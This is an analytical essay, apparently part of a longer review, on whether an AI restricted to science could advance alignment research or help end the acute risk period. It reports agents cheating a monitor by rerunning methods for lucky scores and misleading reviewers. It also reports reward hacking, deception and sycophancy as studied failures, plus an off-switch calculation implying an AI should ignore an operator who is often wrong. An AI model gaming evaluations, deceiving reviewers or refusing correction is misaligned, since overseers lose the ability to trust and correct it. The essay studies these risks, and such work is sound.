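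Each of these networks had fewer than 10,000 parameters, so a 70-billion-parameter model is more than seven million times larger. Later work covered networks that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. For 45% of them, a proof could guarantee at least 95% accuracy, but checking the proof was only three times faster than testing every input.

A science-only AI could probably go much further, since a program can check every proof and score it by its length. As with software verification, though, someone has to state what to prove, and "never deceives a user" lacks the exact meaning that "picks the largest number" has.

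*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, extends proof to an AI's effects on the world. The approach needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI's actions meet the specification. Dalrymple designed ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme around this idea.

A science-only AI could do nearly all the work of designing a controller for an electricity grid, for example. Britain's grid has to keep its frequency between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz, and the equations that govern it are well known. Demand depends on what people do, but the designer can require the controller to cope with any demand from, say, 15 to 60 gigawatts. Cryptographers use the same worst-case reasoning, which lets them ignore an attacker's motives.

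Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that most serious threats from AI are too complex to model this way. For example, proving that a chatbot won't harm its users would require a mathematical model of how users react to what they read, and people would have to decide what counts as harm. The objection is convincing for general AI but much weaker for a grid controller.

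In late 2025, ARIA dropped a plan to fund a new organisation for the programme's machine-learning work and concentrated instead on mathematical tools for describing systems and checking guarantees. The programme had not produced a guarantee for a general AI.

### Looking inside a model that knows about people

Interpretability researchers develop transparency tools like those that Hubinger's design relies on. One common method trains a second network to rebuild the first network's internal activity from a long list of "features", using only a few at a time. It minimises

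(error in the rebuilt activity)² + λ × (total strength of the active features)

where a higher λ makes it use fewer features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic applied this to its model Claude 3 Sonnet and produced lists of up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active for any one fragment of text.

The formula for finding features contains nothing about people, so a science-only AI could improve it. But someone still has to interpret the features. Anthropic's researchers found one that responded to flattering praise, and they could recognise it only because they knew what flattery was. A science-only AI could report that feature 20,000,000 makes certain outputs more likely, but people or a general model would have to name it.

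Studying a network's internals might also break the restriction, because it reveals what the network learned from its data, as in microscope AI, and much of a language model's data is about people. A science-only AI that learned to read Claude's internals well could learn about flattery from them, even if its own training data contained no human writing. Developers could let it practise only on networks trained on physics or board games, so that it wouldn't learn about people, but the methods it found might miss the kinds of deception that matter most.

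### Preferences, oversight and lies

Companies often train language models on people's choices between two answers. The usual formula gives each answer a score and assumes that the chance of a person preferring A to B is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where *a* and *b* are the two scores. If A scores one point higher, people should choose it 73% of the time. Fitting the scores is ordinary statistics. But if people choose A because it flatters them, the fitted score rises just as it would if A were more accurate. Telling the two apart requires knowing something about the people who chose.

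Research on oversight has a similar division. In AI debate, two AIs argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei showed in 2018 that, in an idealised version with perfect debaters, a judge can settle much harder questions than it could alone. A science-only AI could prove more theorems like this. Finding out whether debate helps real people requires experiments. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answering questions about stories they couldn't read were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. A science-only AI could analyse such results, but it would struggle to predict which misleading arguments people would find convincing.

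Tests for deception are harder still. They have to show that a model knows the truth and says something else, so the tester usually gives the model a reason to lie, such as an employer who wants a reassuring press release. Making that reason realistic requires knowledge of employers and the public.

The table assumes that people choose the research questions. "Reachable" means that the restriction would not prevent the work, even if nobody knows how to finish it.

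| Task | What the AI has to model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Learning theory | Functions and data | Reachable |
| Mechanistic estimates for random networks | Weights and random inputs | Reachable |
| Mechanistic estimates for language models | Weights, and what users write | Partly reachable |
| Compact proofs | Weights and a formal statement | Reachable if someone can write the statement |
| Guaranteed-safe control of machines | Physics, with limits that people set | Partly reachable |
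| Finding features inside a language model | Patterns of activity | Partly reachable, but may reveal human concepts |
| Naming those features | Human concepts | Out of reach |
| Theory of debate or of obedient agents | Idealised agents | Partly reachable, but risky |
| Learning from people's preferences | What people want, and how they misjudge | Out of reach |
| Designing tests for deception or flattery | What people believe, and how to mislead them | Out of reach |

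Hubinger's conclusion is therefore too broad as a claim about research tasks. It is closer to the truth about the final goal of aligning a general AI, because most of the work such a system could do helps with that only when someone connects it to what people want.

### An experiment with automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran the best test so far of how much alignment research AI can do. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to fix in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the measure of success instead of doing what people want).

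Four agents first surveyed earlier research. Five others then worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, and submitted the code to a monitor that checked for rule-breaking. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

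The score measured how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five tests. A method that closed 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three tests would score 43%, but it would score zero if it made no progress on one of them. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

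In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the AI agents' best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking and 82% for deception, but only 26% for sycophancy. For all ten failures, they also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven failures for which human researchers submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one each time. The comparison favours the agents, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. For deception, the average human idea closed only 20% of the gap, but the best one came much closer to the agents' result.

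The agents were general models, so their success doesn't show that a science-only AI could do the same. Such an AI could do only some of the steps.

| Step | Could a science-only AI do it? |
|---|---|
| Choose the failures and tests | No, but people did this in the experiment too |
| Survey earlier research | Only the mathematics of training methods |
| Design the training objective | Probably |
| Create training examples | Only by rearranging material that people supplied |
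| Train the small model | Yes |
| Score the result | Yes for fixed rules; no for judging conversations |
| Detect cheating | It could check code and data, but would miss misleading descriptions |

In one set of comparisons, Chen and colleagues restricted either the agents' training objective or their data, and the objective mattered more. This is encouraging because designing an objective is largely mathematics. It also helps that most methods built their training examples partly from the small model's own answers, so the researcher didn't have to write them all.

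A restricted AI could do almost all of the work on one failure, concealing uncertainty. Answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time, and this doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. The held-out test for this failure used science questions. A restricted AI could do very little of the work on social bias and privacy, because those failures consist of treating people badly.

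A science-only AI asked to make a model less sycophantic might learn that a certain change raises the score without learning what the score measures. If the tests contained only users with false beliefs, it could train the model to disagree with everyone without detecting the problem. General agents have this problem too. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three cases at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, warns that scores often fail to capture the intent of the task and that agents often misunderstand it.

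Developers might try to hide the human content by replacing the words the AI sees with numbers. This probably wouldn't work for long, because language models already receive text as numbers and learn a great deal about people from the patterns in them.

The monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, the agent reran the same method to get a higher score by chance, which requires no understanding of people. In eight, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer, which a science-only AI would find harder. The restriction would therefore prevent some kinds of cheating but not the most common one.

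After an earlier experiment with automated researchers, Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck was shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. A science-only AI can't help design evaluations for most failures. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests using automated researchers to test and improve evaluation methods, but experiments on how well people catch an AI's mistakes need human judges or convincing imitations of them.

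*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) explains that weak evaluation is dangerous because, if people keep only the research that looks right to them, the remaining mistakes will be the ones they are least likely to notice. This can happen even if the AI knows nothing about its reviewers, because the reviewers themselves filter out the mistakes they notice. Keeping models of humans out of the AI therefore doesn't solve the problem, but machine-checked proofs do, as long as they prove the right statement.

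### Agents without people

Some alignment research concerns agents in general. Decision theory, for example, studies how an agent should choose, whether it is a person, a company or a program. An audience member at Garrabrant's 2021 discussion with Shah suggested that thinking about AI safety might require only decision theory. If so, a science-only AI could do the central work without modelling humans.

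Garrabrant answered that thinking about agents in general is "already scary, but not as scary" as thinking about people. Shah said that developers who want to exclude all the reasoning an AI could use to turn on them should probably exclude general agency too.

A simple model of the off switch, of the kind studied in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), shows why the subject is both useful and worrying. Suppose an AI's plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its operator and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Carrying out the plan is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the operator knows whether the plan is good, asking first raises the average to 6, because the operator will allow a good plan and stop a bad one.

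Now suppose the operator makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. Asking is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is better than acting alone only if *e* is below 40%. The calculation gives the AI a reason to accept correction, and could help researchers design AIs that accept it. But it also implies that the AI should ignore its operator when *e* is above 40%. A science-only AI could derive the result by treating the operator as an unknown quantity, and would need only an estimate of how often real people are wrong to apply it to them.

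Developers could reduce the risk by giving the AI individual theorems to prove instead of asking it to explore the theory of agents. An AI that proves one theorem about off switches learns less about controlling its situation than one that searches for new theorems. But people would then have to come up with the theorems, which may be harder than proving them.

### Helping the researchers instead

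A science-only AI might also speed up alignment research by making the researchers more capable. Hubinger suggests whole-brain emulation as one way to make STEM AI more useful for alignment, though he says it is quite unclear whether this is possible or would help.

Garrabrant gave a deliberately silly example in which an AI turns Jupiter into a supercomputer and invents a brain scanner, and people then run an enormous tree of human minds that consult one another. Hubinger describes such a tree as the ideal that iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) approximates. In IDA, developers train an AI on the work of people assisted by earlier versions of it. Garrabrant thinks real minds would be much safer than a trained imitation. Another participant proposed emulating a group of alignment researchers for a hundred virtual years in five minutes, about ten million times faster than real time.

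Brain mapping is still far from that. Researchers published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. In 2024 a consortium completed a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with about 84,000 neurons and 500 million connections, together with recordings of many of the neurons' activity. The whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger. A project by Harvard and Google that began in 2023 aims to map 2% to 3% of it over five years.

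A human brain is a much larger task. Images of a cubic millimetre of human brain, published in 2024, took up 1.4 million gigabytes. At the same resolution, a whole brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would need about 1.7 trillion gigabytes.

Besides storage, another obstacle is that a wiring map doesn't show exactly how strong each connection is or how it changes as the animal learns. This is one reason nobody has fully emulated the worm after four decades. Philip Shiu and colleagues had more success with a narrower goal in 2024, when they used the fly map to simulate how the brain responds to tastes. About 90% of the predictions they tested were correct. But reflexes such as feeding are far simpler than a mind that could do research.

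A science-only AI could help emulate human researchers by designing faster microscopes and tracing neurons through the images, because people can check its work against the tissue. It couldn't tell whether an emulated mathematician still had the original's judgement, so people who knew her would have to test that. The developers would also have to keep the finished emulation away from the AI, because the emulation is itself a model of a human. An emulated researcher would still be a person, and she might refuse the job or use her speed for something else.

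Intelligence enhancement could begin sooner but might take longer to matter. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos, with the genetic predictors then available, would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points on average. Better predictors would increase the gain, but the child would still need over 20 years to become a researcher. ARC's director expects that if current alignment methods fail, efforts to buy time will provide months or years, not decades.

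Enhancing adults would be faster, but nobody knows how to enhance them much. By late 2025 the company Neuralink had put brain implants into about a dozen people with severe paralysis, mainly to let them control computers. The implants restore a lost ability but don't improve reasoning. A science-only AI might find a safe drug that gave researchers two more productive hours on top of an eight-hour day. For a field of 1,000 people, this would be like hiring another 250. That would be useful, but a large donor could pay for those hires without any new science.

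## Could such a system end the acute risk period?

Extra research hours help only if nobody builds a catastrophic general AI first. During the acute risk period, nothing reliably prevents someone from building one. The most ambitious hope for a science-only AI is that its inventions would end this period.

An action that ends the acute risk period is a pivotal act, though the term was first defined differently. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* quotes Yudkowsky's original definition, actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". He guarded the definition because he expected people to stretch it. Arbital's *Pivotal act* adds that researchers first used "pivotal" for catastrophes too, but by late 2021 they used it for good events that secure a win or make one much more likely. A cheap malaria vaccine could save hundreds of thousands of lives a year, but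 it wouldn't be a pivotal act, because someone could still build a catastrophic AI the following year.

### MIRI's reasoning in 2017

MIRI (2017) explained its strategy by starting from a good long-term future and working backwards through the steps most likely to lead to it. It argued that people would need a long, stable period to decide what future they want, because anyone who rushed that decision would probably get it badly wrong. The acute risk period would have to end first. MIRI thought this would take a "risk-mitigating technology", and that the most likely way to get one soon enough was to have an AGI (artificial general intelligence) help invent it.

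MIRI expected such a project could succeed by automating "a reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks". The developers should give the AGI only the abilities those tasks require, since each extra ability would make alignment harder. They would also need strong security, a big enough lead to spend time on safety, and a good account of what every part of the system was doing. MIRI did not believe any existing project met all its conditions.

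*Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* corrects two misreadings of that document. MIRI was describing what it would be least surprised to see if things went well, and had no plan to build an AGI itself. It also wanted developers both to minimize the system's abilities and to work extremely hard on safety. According to a comment below the post, the most promising kind of system would never search for solutions to problems its developers don't want solved. That is close to the aim of a science-only AI.

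MIRI suggests that scientific tasks might be enough to end the acute risk period. Supporters of a science-only AI also need to show that a system trained only on science could do those tasks, which MIRI doesn't claim. The AGI in MIRI's account could be a general system that its developers direct at a few tasks.

### Three months to two years

In his 2021 debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky predicted that once developers can scale an AGI to dangerously superhuman levels, there will be at best three months to two years in which only a very few of them have one. After that, too many people will be able to destroy the world. In his view, one of the first developers therefore has to use its AGI to stop the others before then. He thinks this will take something people can't do without such an AGI, since otherwise they could do it now.

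His example is to build tiny machines that copy themselves in the open air and use them to melt every GPU, the type of chip that trains and runs most AI. He says he doesn't intend to do this. He uses it to show how powerful and politically unacceptable he expects any sufficient act to be. He also thinks it would be a poor technical choice, because machines that operate in the world would need a lot of alignment work. He has an easier act in mind but doesn't name it.

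Melting every GPU once would not end the acute risk period. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year. Next year's production then equals the whole present stock, so if the factories survived, they could replace every melted chip in about a year. The machines would have to keep melting chips, or someone would have to control the factories.

Yudkowsky advises choosing the act that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, even if another act looks less drastic. This is much of the appeal of a science-only AI. By this standard, a drastic act that requires only chemistry could be safer than a gentle one that requires psychology. He told Ngo that if an AI could make a pivotal act possible just by proving theorems, that would "immediately trump everything else" as a line of research. But the only example in their debate was a hypothetical one, in which aliens would trade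 an aligned superintelligence for a proof of the abc conjecture.

The window is also short compared with the time laboratory work takes. If each experiment takes five weeks, as growing a strawberry does, a lab could run two rounds in three months and about 20 in two years. A science-only AI would have to finish most of its work before the window opened, while general AI was still too weak to be dangerous.

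### Garrabrant's three claims

In his discussion with Shah, Garrabrant combined three claims: developers might be able to make an AI that only solves problems in fields like physics, it might be safer, and it might be enough to save the world. All three have to be true, so the chance of success is

P(possible) × P(safer, if possible) × P(sufficient, if possible and safer)

The percentages below are only illustrations, since neither man gave figures for the three claims.

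| View | Possible in time | Safer | Sufficient | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 60% | 80% | 20% | 9.6% |
| Doubtful | 40% | 60% | 5% | 1.2% |
| Very doubtful | 20% | 50% | 1% | 0.1% |

The product of these probabilities can't be larger than the smallest of them. In the doubtful case, even a proof that a science-only AI was possible and safer would raise the product only to 5%, the probability that such an AI would be enough to end the acute risk period. Better AI technology can't raise that limit, because whether the AI would be enough depends mostly on what the world is like.

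Garrabrant illustrated this with an imaginary world where the laws of physics give unlimited computing power to anyone who reverses one particular hash, a calculation that is easy to do but extremely hard to undo. People there could use a purely mathematical AI to reverse the hash, then use the computing power they gained to run his enormous tree of consulting human minds. Our world has no known equivalent. He took the example to show that such a route isn't ruled out in principle, but admitted that he couldn't give a good story for how it would work under actual physics.

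He put the chance that such a system would suffice as "small but non-negligible" and thought that was enough to justify research. Shah was slightly more pessimistic about all three claims. Shah preferred methods that learn from people, such as IDA, which he thought were over a hundred times more likely to work.

Most of their disagreement about what to study comes from how promising they find the alternatives. Suppose Shah gives IDA a 60% chance of working and a science-only AI 0.5%. If the two are independent, trying both raises the chance that at least one works from 60% to 60.2%. Now suppose a pessimist gives all other plans a total of 2% and a science-only AI 1%. Adding the science-only AI raises the chance from 2% to nearly 3%, an increase of almost half. With numbers like these, which are also invented, someone can think a plan will almost certainly fail and still want more people to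 work on it.

### From an invention to control

Shah had also argued, in an earlier written exchange, that an AI that can't model people can't consider how society will respond to its actions. People would therefore have to plan the pivotal act, with the AI contributing a narrow "superpower" such as a new technology. He thought this would be particularly hard to carry out, though he said he had little more than intuition to go on.

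The history of nuclear weapons suggests that people can supply a strategy for a new technology, but that the strategy might fail. The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. That monopoly lasted about twice as long as the longest window Yudkowsky expects. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused. The US government had plenty of advisers who understood people, but it couldn't turn its lead into lasting control.

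Ben Pace, who asked Garrabrant and Shah questions after their discussion, was more optimistic about technical leads. He thought he could describe various ways someone who invented nuclear weapons in 1800 could gain a strategic advantage. Shah doubted that this would be easy "unless you're already a big power in the world". Another participant, Donald Hobson, imagined a magic map that could destroy any city at a touch, and couldn't see how to take over the world with it even if he accepted massive destruction. Pace answered that the inventor might gain influence peacefully by offering people something valuable enough.

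Shah's point is stronger for a private company, which has to obey the laws of the country it operates in. If its AI invented a decisive weapon, the government would probably take charge of it. The result would then depend on that government's judgement, which the AI could not improve.

Joe Collman, also in the audience, pointed out that gaining control doesn't make AI safe afterwards, and that making it safe seems to be the tricky part. Bensinger addresses this in another exchange, where he says the pivotal act only has to give people time to do that work. He thinks they would need decades of experience with working AGIs to align one fully with human values. A pivotal act would let them wait that long, or stop waiting sooner if the work went faster than expected.

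A critic replied that a group with this power would become a kind of world government and be strongly tempted to use the AI for other purposes. Controlling GPUs wouldn't work forever, because people can build other kinds of computer. Bensinger accepts that the risks and moral hazards are serious, but thinks they are better than letting everyone build dangerous AI.

The length of the wait matters a lot. If control had a 2% chance of failing each year, it would last two years 96% of the time but 30 years only about 55% of the time. A science-only AI could improve the odds by designing better monitoring equipment, but it couldn't keep the people in charge honest.

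### Making dangerous AI easier to build

Hubinger worries that a science-only AI could make the acute risk period worse. He refers to an idea from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials, someone eventually would. Bostrom thinks a world that draws a black ball could survive only with much more effective policing and global governance than ours has.

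In Hubinger's version, the dangerous inventions are those that make unaligned AI easier to build, such as better chips. Suppose each developer of general AI has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. With five developers, the total risk is about 0.5% a year. If better chips make development so cheap that there are 500 developers, the risk rises to about 39% a year, even though each one is as careful as before.

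Besides steering the AI towards brain emulation, as Hubinger suggests, developers could refuse to let it work on chips or machine learning. That would rule out some of its most profitable products and be hard to enforce. A better method for simulating materials, for example, could help engineers make processors as well as solar cells. The owners could keep such results secret, but then fewer people would benefit.

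### Does planning a pivotal act cause harm?

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Andrew Critch (2022) argues that AI developers do harm merely by intending to shut down their rivals by force. Other companies would fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they would race harder and take more risks. Such a developer would have to hire people willing to be hostile towards the rest of the world, and that team would find it hard to trust outsiders or, eventually, each other. If they did get a powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

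Critch agrees that the world would be in danger if other projects went on to build unsafe AGI, but not that the first developer must therefore stop them itself. Long before the developer had an AGI, it could show surprising capabilities to influential outsiders and help them regulate the technology. He even wants humanity to have a way to disable AI hardware in an emergency, such as devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, but he doesn't want AI developers to build or control it.

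A sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), describes how many institutions could reach a safe state together. Companies could make the internet much more secure while states installed devices to shut down rogue AIs in their own territory. No single organisation would have to impose the whole change, and it could happen gradually.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Other commenters argued that the emergency switch could be simple enough to make very secure, but software that recognises a rogue AI would have to be complex and would need regular updates, so an AI might find a way to deceive it.

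A commenter on Critch's first essay objected that people who favour pivotal acts usually do so because they don't expect to persuade governments, and that telling them the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if the United Nations isn't interested. Another commenter said that the more technical ability a group has, the less political ability it needs, and vice versa. A science-only AI would increase only technical ability, so its owners would still need a lot of political ability unless the technology was overwhelming.

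Critch is right about developers who plan to attack their competitors, because those competitors would fear a science-only AI's weapons as much as a general AI's. His objection is much weaker against developers who publish their results or give them to governments, and most of the useful things a science-only AI could make don't require secrecy or force.

### MIRI turns to policy

MIRI later lost most of its hope for a technical route. In 2020, Soares concluded that the research programme MIRI had started in 2017 had largely failed. In its next published strategy, MIRI (2024) said the alignment field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Its new main goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

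Part of the reason was that, after ChatGPT's release, politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. MIRI still wrote that its policy efforts seemed very unlikely to save humanity, though every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. If governments wouldn't agree to a halt, it wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to impose a halt later. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI colleague, disagreed with the emphasis on policy and wanted more technical research, partly to help regulators set safety standards.

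In the same document, Soares proposed that researchers could stop trying to build AGI from scratch and instead emulate human brains or improve people's thinking. He and Yudkowsky believe people should become more intelligent before they attempt to solve alignment. A science-only AI might help with that, but governments would have to prevent others from building AGI in the meantime.

### Five possible routes

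A pivotal act by one developer is only one way a science-only AI might help end the acute risk period. In each route below, people have to supply something the AI can't.

| Route | What the AI supplies | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive technology | An invention that rivals can't resist or quickly copy | A plan, the authority to carry it out, and decades of stable control |
| Faster human researchers | Brain scanners, or drugs and devices that improve thinking | Volunteers, a solution to alignment, and enough time to find it |
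| A verified agreement | Sensors, tamper-evident hardware and proofs about what chips are doing | A treaty, inspectors and a response to cheating |
| Defences | Secure software, air filtration and early warning of outbreaks | Money, installation and maintenance |
| Benefits without general AI | Medicines, materials and cheap energy | Laws against general AI, and a way to share the benefits |

The first route looks weak because the most dramatic candidate, molecular nanotechnology, would probably take years of experiments. The second is slower still, since nobody can yet fully emulate even a worm's brain. Soares's version of it needs an international agreement to allow enough time, so it can't replace the third route.

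An agreement to limit AI would need a rule based on something measurable, and the usual choice is the amount of computing. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a limit of 10²⁷ operations for training an AI. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach that limit. A site of that size would be difficult to hide because it uses so much electricity.

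Such a rule would get weaker over time. If better methods cut the computing needed for the same result to a third each year, then after four years about 1,200 chips could do in the same 290 days what once took 100,000. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and a science-only AI that worked on more efficient training would make their job harder.

A science-only AI could also make it easier to check how a country uses its chips. It could design hardware that reliably records what a chip has done without revealing trade secrets, using the same worst-case reasoning as cryptographers. Inspectors would then need to check only a sample of the chips. If a country registered all its chips but secretly used 1% of them for a forbidden project, checking 300 at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one of those. Random checks would miss chips that were never registered,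 so inspectors would also have to track what leaves the factories.

Better monitoring can remove one excuse for refusing to sign a treaty, but it doesn't give a government a reason to want the treaty. The sensor network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017. But the treaty opened for signature in 1996 and had still not entered into force by 2025, because several of the countries that must ratify it hadn't done so.

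Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, favours the fourth route. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, ideally ones that don't give anyone central control. A science-only AI would be well suited to much of his list, such as secure software and protection against airborne disease, but less suited to his defences against misinformation, because they depend on how people decide what to trust.

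Defences would end the acute risk period only if they blocked every route to a global catastrophe. If an AI had ten independent routes and defenders had a 95% chance of blocking each, they would have only about a 60% chance of blocking all ten. An AI much more intelligent than its opponents might also find a route they had not anticipated. Defences could still make a weaker AI's attack fail, in which case governments would survive the attack and be warned by it.

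In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin suggests supplementing defence with a way to cut the world's available computing by 90% to 99% for one or two years in an emergency. Large AI systems would need chips that keep running only if three international bodies renew their approval every week. This resembles MIRI's off switch, and a science-only AI would be well suited to designing the chips. Governments would still have to make manufacturers use them, and the three bodies would have to be willing to withhold approval.

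Aguirre's proposal is closest to the fifth route. He worries most about AI that combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and thinks people could get most of what they want from powerful tools that lack at least one of these. A science-only AI would be such a tool if it had limited autonomy.

A science-only AI could make general AI less tempting by providing some of the same benefits. Suppose a government expects general AI to be worth +100 if it goes well and −900 if it goes badly. If the only alternative is worth nothing, building general AI looks worthwhile as long as the risk of disaster is below 10%. If a science-only AI would provide 60 of the 100, the risk has to be below 4%. The argument is weaker if other countries will build general AI anyway, since holding back then prevents little of the danger. Demand for general AI also comes mostly from ordinary work that a science-only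 AI can't do. This is why Aguirre wants legal limits and strict liability as well as better tools.

### Prospects in late 2026

All these routes were easier to imagine when people thought the first powerful AI might be specialised. By late 2026, several companies had general models that could do advanced mathematics and run for days, and the political argument had moved to how fast those companies should go. A July 2026 letter was titled "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September.

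Amodei's essay set out three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the first and that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised to match it. Evaluators can find problems, but they don't slow a company down. The other two steps require rivals to act together, but ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

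On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that no court can enforce. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). In early October, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026).

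The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about superintelligence, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). This is much less than a treaty, but any treaty would probably have to start with talks like these.

None of these measures ends the acute risk period, because a developer could comply with all of them and still build a dangerous system. But they give some support to Critch's view that evidence can persuade outsiders to act. They also suggest that MIRI was right to see more room for political progress than it had expected a few years earlier. The missing pieces are mostly agreement and enforcement, which a science-only AI can't supply.

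Such a system would probably be most useful for helping to verify an agreement, and second most useful for defence. Both kinds of work produce physical devices or software that other people can test, and neither requires one group to gain control of the world. But general models can already do some of this work. If a general model writes secure software and an independent program checks the proof, it makes little difference whether the model understands people.

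The restriction would matter more for equipment that nobody can fully check. Suppose the United States and China need a seal that shows whether someone has opened a cabinet of chips. A general AI with its own aims might know what inspectors tend to overlook and design a seal with a flaw they would miss. An AI without models of humans would find this much harder. Each government could also ask its own engineers to attack the seal, which would catch some deliberate flaws no matter who designed it.

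Timing is a serious problem for this plan. If developers began building a broad science-only AI in late 2026, companies with general models would probably keep improving them while it was being built. Governments might have to agree to slow general AI before the science-only AI was ready to help them verify the agreement. They would then have to begin with cruder methods, such as inspecting large data centres and counting chips. The science-only AI could later help them make the agreement last.
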